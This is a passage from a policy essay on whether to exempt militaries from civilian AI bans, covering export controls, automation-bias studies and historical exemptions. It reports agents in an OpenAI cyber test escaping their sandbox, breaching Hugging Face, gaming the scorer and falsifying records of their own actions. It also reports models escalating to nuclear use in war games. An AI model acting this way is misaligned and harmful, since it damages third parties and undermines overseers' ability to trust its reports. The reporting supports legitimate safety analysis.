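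The exemption would also strengthen the Pentagon's position in negotiations with AI companies. Early in 2026, Anthropic could refuse to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance because it had many civilian customers. The White House's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies they consider uncooperative, though it allows limited waivers (Breaking Defense, *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon*, 2026). If the government were the only lawful customer, a company that lost its contract would lose its whole business. Legislators therefore could not count on suppliers to restrain military use under a civilian ban.

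Military sales might not sustain AI companies that lose their civilian customers under a ban. Bowne notes that commercial industry funds most AI development, mainly for civilian purposes, whereas the government funded earlier military technologies. Other customers therefore cover most of the cost of the models the armed forces use. For example, if a model cost $5 billion to develop and the Pentagon provided 4 percent of the revenue from it, the Pentagon's share of the cost would be $200 million. If the Pentagon were the only customer, it would have to pay the full $5 billion, 25 times as much.

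The military also draws on civilian talent. The NSA has brought in about six Anthropic engineers to use Mythos for intelligence work, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of *Financial Times* reporting (2026). Those engineers learned their trade at a company that sells mostly to civilians. During a long ban, fewer young people would train for a profession in which the military was the only employer, so the military would have fewer experts to draw on.

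The effect on military AI could therefore reverse over time. In the first year or two, the exempt sector might gain cheap chips and experienced staff. Later it would lack the revenue, the new graduates and the millions of users whose complaints reveal a model's faults. A rival state that had kept its civilian industry could then overtake it.

### How milder civilian rules affect an exempt military

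Licensing duties and bans on particular uses can also affect armed forces that are exempt from them. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025) describes three ways this can happen. Cheverton, who worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence for 15 years, wrote the paper for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored it.

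Civilian rules can affect which tools companies build, what data they can use, which skills workers learn and which problems they work on. If a government limited AI in policing, for example, companies would sell fewer surveillance programs, and the ones intelligence agencies still wanted could cost more.

Courts can also restrict what an exempt agency does. Outside military operations, a judge might apply civilian law to domestic counter-terrorism or hold an agency liable for an accident at a base. Because of this risk, an agency's lawyers might advise against using a system long before any court rules on it.

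Civilian rules can also add hidden costs and security risks. Suppliers have to pay for compliance and may pass the cost on to the military. A government register of AI models could help a hostile state even if it left out every military system, because it might describe the commercial model on which a military system runs. A hacker who stole that entry would know where to start looking for weaknesses.

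Cheverton does not estimate the size of these effects. Some civilian rules could help the military. Cheverton recommends that defence ministries adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools where they can, because this would save money and make commercial products easier to use. Common safety standards would also reduce the danger where military drones and civilian aircraft share airspace.

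The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another US think tank, predicted more harm in Europe. CNAS's *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (2024) argued that the Act would affect the development of military systems despite the exemption, because the technology is dual use. Companies might become less able to build systems that future armies would find useful.

CNAS's prediction is plausible for a company that sells the same image-recognition software to airports and armies, but much less plausible for one that sells only to armies. CNAS published its argument before the EU AI Act came into force. Because the EU has postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of the costs CNAS feared could not have arisen yet.

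### The export controls of June 2026

The US government's June 2026 restriction of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how government users can fare when a restriction has no written military exemption. Both were versions of the same underlying model, as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for finding and fixing software flaws.

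Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Bessent about it, and officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Lau and colleagues recount that Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow weakness did not justify withdrawing them.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The order did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find.

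Government users mostly kept an older model, Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using it in April, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Soon after the order, Breaking Defense reported that experts believed the NSA's version was unaffected. CISA, the US civilian cyberdefence agency, received full access to Mythos Preview at about the time of the order, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 17 June 2026).

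Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order* reports that the network company Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed they also still had the older model. But Enisa, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join the programme, learned that it would not get access.

Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 24 June 2026). This is compatible with the report that the NSA kept "Claude Mythos" under a waiver, if the waiver covered only Mythos Preview.

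Government agencies were then among the first to get Mythos 5 back. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore it to about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that the public still had to wait for Fable 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

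Eighteen days were too few for engineers or investors to move into defence work, so the leakage rate can't be estimated from this case, but it does show how quickly a restriction can hurt companies. The legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued the government over what it called "existential" harm to its developers in Canada. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that even companies on good terms with the administration would now see how suddenly it could damage their business. That could make companies more eager to win the government's favour through defence work, or more reluctant to depend on it. Shanahan also expected open-source models with similar abilities within a few months. If he is right, controls on a single American company would not hold back rival states for long.

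The case also changed who sees new models first. While settling the dispute, Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to models that could affect national security, ITPro reports. In late June, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the White House had vetted. By October the administration had what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had not published the rules, so outsiders did not know which models they covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

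A licensing system of this kind can have some of the effects of a military exemption without containing one. If agencies receive each model a month before the public, they gain a month's advantage over civilian users with every release, and a longer review extends it. A foreign government would find no exemption in the law to object to, but it would have good reason to assume that American intelligence agencies were already using models it could not yet buy.

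## Estimating the effect on safety

A civilian ban with a military exemption stops some dangerous work and moves some to the exempt sector. Total risk can rise if the work that moves becomes much more dangerous there.

Suppose a ban stops 90 units of civilian work, each of which carries one unit of risk. The ban removes 90 units of risk. If the leakage rate, *L*, is 30 percent, 27 units of work resume in the exempt sector. If a unit of work there is *r* times as risky as it was in the restricted sector, the 27 units add 27 × *r* units of risk. The ban lowers total risk only if 27 × *r* is less than 90, or in general if

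*L* × *r* < 1

If *L* is 0.3, the break-even value of *r* is about 3.3, so the ban would increase overall risk only if military work were more than three times as risky as civilian work.

Military work that was already under way does not appear in the condition, which assumes that the ban leaves its risk unchanged. That is optimistic if the military relied on civilian researchers to find faults in its models. Suppose the military was doing 10 units of work, as safely as the companies, and the ban makes all military work *r* times as risky, old and new. The break-even values are then lower:

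| Leakage rate | Break-even *r* if existing military work stays as safe as before | Break-even *r* if the ban makes all military work riskier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |

The gap is widest when leakage is low, because the military is then mostly doing work it would have done anyway.

The condition also assumes that doubling the work doubles the risk. This is reasonable for small, separate harms, such as a program mistaking one person for another, but doubtful for loss of control, because one large project may build a system that several small ones could not. Suppose a project's risk grows with the square of its size, and nine companies and a military laboratory each do 10 units of work. Each project then has a risk of 100, and the total is 1,000. After a ban with 30 percent leakage, the laboratory does 37 units of work and has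 a risk of 1,369. Total work has fallen by 63 percent, but total risk has risen by 37 percent, even though the laboratory is as careful as the companies were.

The calculation also leaves out foreign rivals, whose response could add risk that neither *L* nor *r* measures. Nobody has measured *r*, but it probably differs a great deal between harms, such as officers trusting a faulty program and a model escaping from a laboratory, so the evidence for each harm has to be considered separately.

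### Military and civilian safety practice

Armed forces had formal safety rules long before AI companies existed. The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest, and defines how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace such thresholds to the nuclear engineers of the Cold War. One of them, Chauncey Starr, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered similar to the risks of routine living. Governments have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI.

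The chain of command, like military guards and closed networks, is a reason to expect a low *r*. An official has to accept any serious risk that remains in a weapon, so investigators can later find out who accepted it. A commander can also order every unit to stop using a faulty program.

But these practices suit missiles better than neural networks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that weapons certification procedures include few measures designed for AI, and that no binding standards govern how armed forces design, test or deploy it. The performance of AI models often drops sharply in conditions unlike those in their training data. A targeting model trained on pictures of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Even a model with varied training data may do badly in the tropics if engineers tested and adjusted it only in Europe. An army may not discover such weaknesses in peacetime,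 whereas a company with millions of customers hears about many faults within days.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who look for faults. Amazon's researchers were able to find a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had released the model. Only people with security clearances can use a classified model, and if one of them finds a flaw, other laboratories whose models have the same flaw may never hear of it.

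*r* measures the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. An image-recognition program that makes as many mistakes on a battlefield as in a warehouse therefore has an *r* much higher than 1, because mistakes do more harm on a battlefield.

### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Much military AI advises people and leaves the decision to them, so the risk depends partly on how readily they accept bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice that they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

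People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people who knew a little and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate what they know.

The study's figures measure reliance on the AI rather than error, because they count changes to right and wrong answers alike. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

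*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 civilians from the earlier survey did on the same task. The civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. A separate estimate uses only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. It gives the cadets an 8.3 percent chance of following the wrong advice and the civilians 18.2 percent. The two groups failed to switch to correct advice about equally often, but the test could not show whether they distrusted the AI or were confident in their first answers.

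For this one kind of mistake, the estimates would put *r* at a little under 0.5, but it would be wrong for me or a legislator to apply that number to a war.

The cadets were volunteers who answered a survey in safe conditions, and the civilians had done the task three years earlier. The comparison group is also too weak, because the civilian counterpart of an officer who checks targets is a radiologist or an air traffic controller, not a young member of the public.

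Faster decisions can cancel the benefit of better judgment. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting program called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a unit that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If an army makes half as many mistakes per decision but ten times as many decisions, it makes five times as many mistakes in total.

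Orders and habits also matter, and a test of individuals cannot reproduce them. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite error. Under extreme stress, they rejected their computer's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

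### Simulated nuclear crises

Models have behaved more alarmingly in experiments that let them make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of a language model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each copy could choose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran the simulation with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started it from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation, and most did so even when the simulation began in peace. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons.

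Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met in six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

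Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have called it cautious. Armed forces often work under time pressure, so an army that relies on a supplier's ordinary safety tests could miss how the model behaves in a command post. Payne adds that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario's other features.

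The rules of the game probably explain some of the escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a model that made concessions would fall behind. In some scenarios, the leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne's experiment had no human players, and generals might also have escalated under the same rules. But Payne cites an earlier experiment, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

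A simulation of this kind cannot show how often a deployed system would cause harm. The models in these games acted alone, whereas an officer can reject a deployed model's recommendations. Rivera and colleagues also warn that the wording of their prompts probably affected the results. The games cannot be used to estimate *r*, which compares military with civilian work, because they include no civilian work. They are more useful for deciding what to test before an army gives a model a role in a crisis.

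Payne could run the games because anyone can pay to use the three models. If a ban left the newest models available only in classified laboratories, an outside researcher could not repeat the experiment on them.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could write working attacks on known software flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet, without the safeguards that normally block such work. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out through flaws in a server that supplied their software packages. They found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

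Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, but it did not know which model was behind the attack, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Alerts on its own network on 19 July led OpenAI to a store of stolen credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of them matched those taken in the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July.

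Outsiders then learned from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) how many chances OpenAI had missed. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the package server as a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity and staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the server, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff made repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

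OpenAI also let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company, during which they received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI could redact their published account, but the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions.

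OpenAI's report describes agents that were trying to find the solutions to their tasks online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into passing impossible tasks. Hiding the answers better would help if OpenAI is right, but if the investigators are right, developers also need to remove impossible tasks and protect the scorer. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, which matters to anyone who supervises AI by reading such records.

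Other companies benefited more directly. JFrog, which makes the package server's software, learned of the flaws and worked with OpenAI on patches. Axios reported in July that the agents had also used a sandbox on the cloud platform Modal, where a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon. Publishing an accident lets other laboratories with the same weakness fix it, while keeping it secret leaves them at risk of the same accident.

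### What a classified programme would have to disclose

If the same agents had escaped from a defence ministry's laboratory, Hugging Face could still have announced the attack, but the ministry would have had good reasons not to admit responsibility. Doing so would have revealed what its models could do and might have caused a dispute with the victim's government. The ministry might also have wanted to keep the software flaws secret for use in its own operations. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for purposes such as intelligence.

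AI law would require little of the ministry. The EU's AI Act exempts it, and the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would probably require only a contractor to report, and only to the Commerce Department. Military rules might still require a report up the chain of command, which would help the laboratory but not JFrog or the next company that runs the same test.

Armed forces sometimes publish findings about their accidents. The Pentagon released the findings of a review after the Army's live anthrax shipments came to light in 2015. But a private laboratory in Maryland had found the live bacteria, much as Hugging Face found the intruders. Outsiders can't discover an accident this way if it stays inside a secret site.

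The breach also shows that a unit of civilian work was riskier than many people had assumed, which lowers *r* if military laboratories are better isolated. But OpenAI had meant its sandbox to be isolated too, and the agents left through a server that staff had provided for them to install software. A military laboratory also has to supply its models with software, and each route needs the same scrutiny.

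### Whether defence use lowers safety standards

Khlaaf and West argue that selling commercial models to armed forces weakens safety standards. They say AI companies and some AI safety organisations use a supposed race with China to justify adopting AI before it meets the thresholds required of older military technology. They also accuse these groups of weakening the meaning of established terms. In engineering, for example, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A general claim that a model did well on some tests would not qualify. Because military standards can set precedents for civilian ones, Khlaaf and West expect the weaker standards to spread to systems the public uses.

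The Pentagon's recent conduct gives this argument some support. It has cut its main independent testing office by about half while giving millions of staff access to commercial models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was secretly developing safety measures with AI companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether these measures are stricter than the public ones.

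However, some of the standards that Khlaaf and West want to preserve are military. If the Pentagon applied MIL-STD-882 strictly to a language model, the supplier would have to meet thresholds that few civilian customers demand, and civilians might benefit from the extra work. Strict enforcement could therefore raise standards, but defence use lowers them when the buyer is in a hurry and waives its own rules.

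The way armed forces run a model may matter more than the written standard. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A defence ministry that built its own software around the bare model would lose that protection unless it developed something equivalent. The figure comes from one test of one behaviour, but it is far above most of the break-even values.

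### What returns to civilians and what research stops

An estimate of *r* should include the harm a system does after it leaves the exempt sector. Suppose 27 units of work move to the military and each causes one unit of harm there. Suppose also that a third of the resulting products later reach police forces and cause two more units of harm each, because nobody tested them on civilians. The total is then 45 units, and *r* is about 1.7 instead of 1.

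Surveillance tools have moved from military to police use before. In 2016 a company flew wide-area cameras over Baltimore for the city's police, at first without telling the public. Its founder had developed similar technology for American forces in Iraq. The police tested the system openly in 2020. After the test had ended, a federal appeals court held in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) that using the data without a warrant violated the Constitution. Some military technology, such as satellite navigation, greatly benefits civilians, but a ban on civilian development would give police forces more reason to buy from military suppliers and leave them fewer civilian products to compare.

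A ban would also stop some of the research that makes AI safer. Outside researchers need access to capable models to find their faults, and companies need working models to test new safeguards. A military laboratory could hire some of these people, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that classified funding limits publication and international collaboration. A safeguard invented in one secret laboratory would then protect only that laboratory. A ban could also make it harder for civilian defenders to secure software. Willison thinks the Hugging Face breach is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models has this effect.

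How much research would stop depends on the restriction. A pause on training new frontier models would still let researchers study existing ones, which could keep them busy for years. A ban on using existing models would end that work too. Legislators could allow civilian safety research to continue under licence and let researchers with security clearances study the military's models, but the findings would help others only if the researchers could publish at least some of them.

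The loss would make both the military's existing work and any work that moved there riskier. With 2 percent leakage, that lowers the break-even *r* in the earlier table from 50 to 8.5. The experiments give no reason to expect a value near 8.5 for an officer's misplaced trust in a program. OpenAI's factor of 100 makes such a value conceivable for agents that attack the systems around them, and a government that exempts its military laboratories could not rule it out without knowing what safeguards they run.

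## Limiting an exemption: what earlier bans show

A government that exempts its military from an AI restriction can still limit what the exemption covers and how long it lasts. It can replace a general exemption with case-by-case waivers, or add a sunset clause. It can also cap the amount of exempt activity, such as the computation used in training. A law can require the government to report each use to the legislature, or require a named official to sign for it. A reciprocity clause ends the exemption once rival states accept the same limits.

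Earlier restrictions on pollution and weapons used most of these methods of limiting exemptions. The methods worked best when someone outside the armed forces decided on each request and the military had another way to do its job. Time limits and signatures were much less effective on their own.

### Essential uses under the Montreal Protocol

Halons are gases that put out fires without ruining electronics, and armed forces use them in tanks, ships and aircraft. They also destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that its members later tightened, ended halon production in developed countries at the start of 1994.

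The treaty did not exempt the military. Under the UN Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25*, a government that wanted new halon had to apply to the other members. A use was "essential" only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if no acceptable alternative was feasible. Even then, the members would allow new production only if the user had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce its use and leaks, and existing stocks could not meet the need. Technical experts reviewed how much halon the user would need and for how long. In later reports, they had to consider which approved uses no longer qualified.

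The condition about existing stocks mattered most. The members approved no new halon for 1994, partly because enough was available from storage and old equipment. Armed forces and airlines have relied on recycled halon ever since. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), the treaty's expert body, expects halon 1301, the type used in many aircraft and vehicles, to run out in 2035, give or take four years. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/7* urges members to stop destroying reusable halon and to warn the military and other users of a shortage.

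The treaty restricted production and left the use of recycled halon to national law. British rules, which began as EU law, set two dates for each remaining military use. In the engine compartments of military ground vehicles, new equipment could not use halon after 2010, and existing equipment can use it until the end of 2035. Armies therefore know decades in advance when they will need a substitute.

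A pause on AI development could copy this arrangement by letting armed forces run the models they already have and requiring them to apply for permission to train new ones. This would be easier than with halon in one respect, because models do not run out. But an old model falls behind those of rival states, while halon still puts out fires as well as it did in 1994, so armies would probably apply for new models much sooner. Their applications would also be harder to review, because an army would not want to tell foreign experts what it hopes a new model will do, whereas those experts can check how much halon a tank needs without learning many secrets.

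The same treaty also shows what happens when users do not have to apply for an exemption. After the ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, farmers who wanted to keep using it needed their government to nominate each use for approval. The panel received the last such nomination in 2025 and none in 2026. But the treaty exempts methyl bromide for treating goods against quarantine pests or before shipment, and nobody has to apply. Producers made 8,935 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, and the amount in the atmosphere has stopped falling.

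Some quarantine treatments may need methyl bromide for a long time, which explains part of the difference. It does not explain the pre-shipment treatments, for which the panel lists several alternatives that work at least as well. The panel also reports that many countries still confuse the two categories. A general exemption for "defence AI" could likewise outlast its original reason, because no one would have to justify it again.

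The United States caps quantities of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals but warm the climate. Certain users, including the military for "mission-critical" applications, receive set allowances. After its first five-year review, the government renewed the military allowance through 2030 but dropped the one for self-defence sprays, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *EPA finalises fire suppression rule for HFC allowances*. A periodic review can therefore end an allowance, but this case does not show whether it could end a military allowance.

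### One year at a time

US pollution laws apply to the armed forces much as they do to companies, but the president can exempt a federal site in the "paramount interest of the United States", a phrase none of the laws defines. Most of these exemptions last one year, and the president can renew them by making a new determination. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) lists the exemption clauses. Some of them bar the president from waiving certain requirements, such as the Clean Water Act's standards for toxic discharges.

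In 1994, former workers at Groom Lake, the secret Air Force site in Nevada also known as Area 51, and the widows of other workers sued, alleging that hazardous waste had been burned there in open pits. The Environmental Protection Agency then inspected the site, but the government did not want to publish the results. In September 1995, President Bill Clinton exempted Groom Lake from any waste law that would require it to disclose classified information. He limited the exemption to one year and left every other requirement in force (Federal Register, 1995).

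This exemption was narrow on paper. But according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), a federal appeals court held in 1998 that the exemption and the government's privilege to keep state secrets out of court together barred the workers' suits. The rules on handling waste still applied, but the workers could not use the courts to enforce them.

The one-year limit did not end the exemption either. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush renewed it every year until at least September 2003, in almost the same words. Congress received a letter about each renewal. Eleven days after taking office, Bush reported the renewal that Clinton had signed the previous September (White House, *Text of a Letter from the President to the Speaker*, 2001). The reason for the secrecy had not changed, so neither president had much cause to refuse, and renewal did not require a vote in Congress.

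Groom Lake closely resembles a classified AI laboratory. An exemption that lets such a laboratory keep its test results secret could also prevent outsiders from enforcing the duty to run the tests. Drafters can reduce this risk by giving an inspector with a security clearance the power to order changes as well as to inspect.

The Navy's use of sonar had a better outcome. Crews train to find quiet submarines with mid-frequency sonar, whose sound pulses can injure whales. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) reports that the defence secretary exempted the training from the Marine Mammal Protection Act for six months in June 2006 and for two years in January 2007. The second exemption required the Navy to post lookouts, reduce the sonar's power when they saw a marine mammal within 1,000 metres, and switch it off if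 the animal came much closer.

Because the exemption covered only one law, environmental groups sued under others. In its own assessment, the Navy predicted that its exercises off California would cause about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals and 466 permanent injuries to beaked whales. The Navy still concluded that the effects were not significant and did not prepare a full environmental impact statement. A judge halted the exercises in August 2007 and later let them continue with stricter precautions.

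In January 2008 President Bush exempted the Navy's sonar exercises from a coastal protection law. The president can use that exemption only after a court has ruled against the agency, so the government must first defend its case in public. The same day, a White House council used a rule for emergencies to excuse the Navy from the usual environmental review. Two courts rejected this because the Navy had planned the exercises long in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Whales and Sonar* reports that the Supreme Court lifted the disputed precautions in November 2008, five to four. The majority held that the lower courts had given too little weight to the fleet's safety, but it did not decide whether there had been an emergency.

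The two-year exemption still served its purpose. The Navy had said it needed the time to prepare a plan for complying with the law, and by the time the exemption ended in January 2009, the Navy had obtained an ordinary permit for its Southern California ranges. A sunset clause is much more useful when the military can learn to follow the rule before the exemption expires. At Groom Lake, complying would have meant giving up the secret, and more time would not have made that easier.

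The sonar case is a good guide for bans on particular uses of AI, where the law can require precautions and a court can adjust them, but a poor one for research that might lead to loss of control. The courts took 15 months to settle how the Navy should protect whales, and an accident with a dangerous AI system might not leave that much time.

Armed forces also tend to overstate how much they need broader exemptions. The Pentagon told Congress that applying for exemptions case by case was burdensome because it trains at hundreds of sites. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that environmental rules had led the military to cancel, delay or change some training, but that the data did not show overall harm to military readiness.

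### When the person who signs wants the exemption

The exemptions for Groom Lake and the sonar exercises covered military activities, but in 2025 and 2026 the US government used national security clauses to exempt coal plants and oil companies.

The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a source of hazardous air pollution for up to two years. According to the EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*, the technology to meet the standard must be unavailable and the exemption must be in the national security interest. No president had used this power before 2025. That March, the EPA invited companies to apply by email.

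*Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports that President Trump had exempted more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico. About 250,000 people live within a mile of one. A Pennsylvania power plant that supplies much of its electricity to bitcoin mining received its exemption 11 days after the request. The White House did not consult the EPA's scientists, although one of the conditions for an exemption is a technical question.

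The two-year limit was also weaker than it looked. Trump signed the first exemptions for coal plants in April 2025, but the two years start in July 2027, when the plants would have had to comply, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Exempts Coal-Fired Power Plants from Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* explains. The exemptions therefore end more than four years after he signed them, and the president can extend them.

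The Endangered Species Act has an ordinary route to an exemption and a much quicker one for national security. On the ordinary route, a committee of senior officials weighs the project against the alternatives after a public hearing, and five of its seven members must vote for the exemption. Kranz (2026), in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, counts three cases that reached a decision. The committee refused an exemption for one dam and granted one for another. In the third case, the government asked for exemptions for 44 timber sales, and the committee granted 13. On the national security route, the committee "shall grant" the exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary.

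Nobody used that route until March 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth asked for an exemption for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. The committee approved it unanimously, 15 days after the government announced the meeting. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026) says Hegseth based his finding on the uncertainty caused by environmental groups' lawsuits. RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reports that a federal district court later dismissed a challenge because only an appeals court could hear it.

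These cases are a warning for AI law because officials already describe AI in general as a matter of national security. If a defence secretary could exempt any project by finding it necessary, a company could seek an exemption for an ordinary commercial model by arguing that the United States must stay ahead of China. Requiring the secretary to sign each exemption would show who was responsible, but it would limit exemptions only if the secretary had some reason to refuse.

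### Military fuel and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for developed countries. At the Pentagon's urging, governments agreed to exclude military emissions from each country's total if they came from multilateral operations under the UN Charter, such as peacekeeping, or from fuel for international flights and voyages. Countries still had to count emissions from fuel their militaries burned at home.

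The exemption met the Pentagon's objection, but the United States still never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set no limits for developing countries, and the protocol set none.

Kyoto's military exemption also left a lasting gap in the data. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments can choose whether to report their military emissions separately, and many report little or nothing. The political scientist Neta Crawford estimated that the US Defense Department emitted 59 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2017, more than Sweden. In 2022 Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, two British organisations, estimated that the world's armed forces produced 5.5 percent of global emissions, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 7 percent. That figure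 includes emissions from the factories that supply them, which mostly appear in national totals anyway, so the share that Kyoto left out was smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

A legislator who exempts military AI without requiring reports would have the same difficulty. Nobody could set a sensible cap later, or tell whether work had moved from companies to the military, without knowing how much the military did at the start. The gap would be more serious for some kinds of AI than it is for climate change. A treaty that misses 5 percent of emissions loses roughly 5 percent of its benefit, but a single exempt AI project might be enough to cause loss of control.

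### The Mine Ban Treaty

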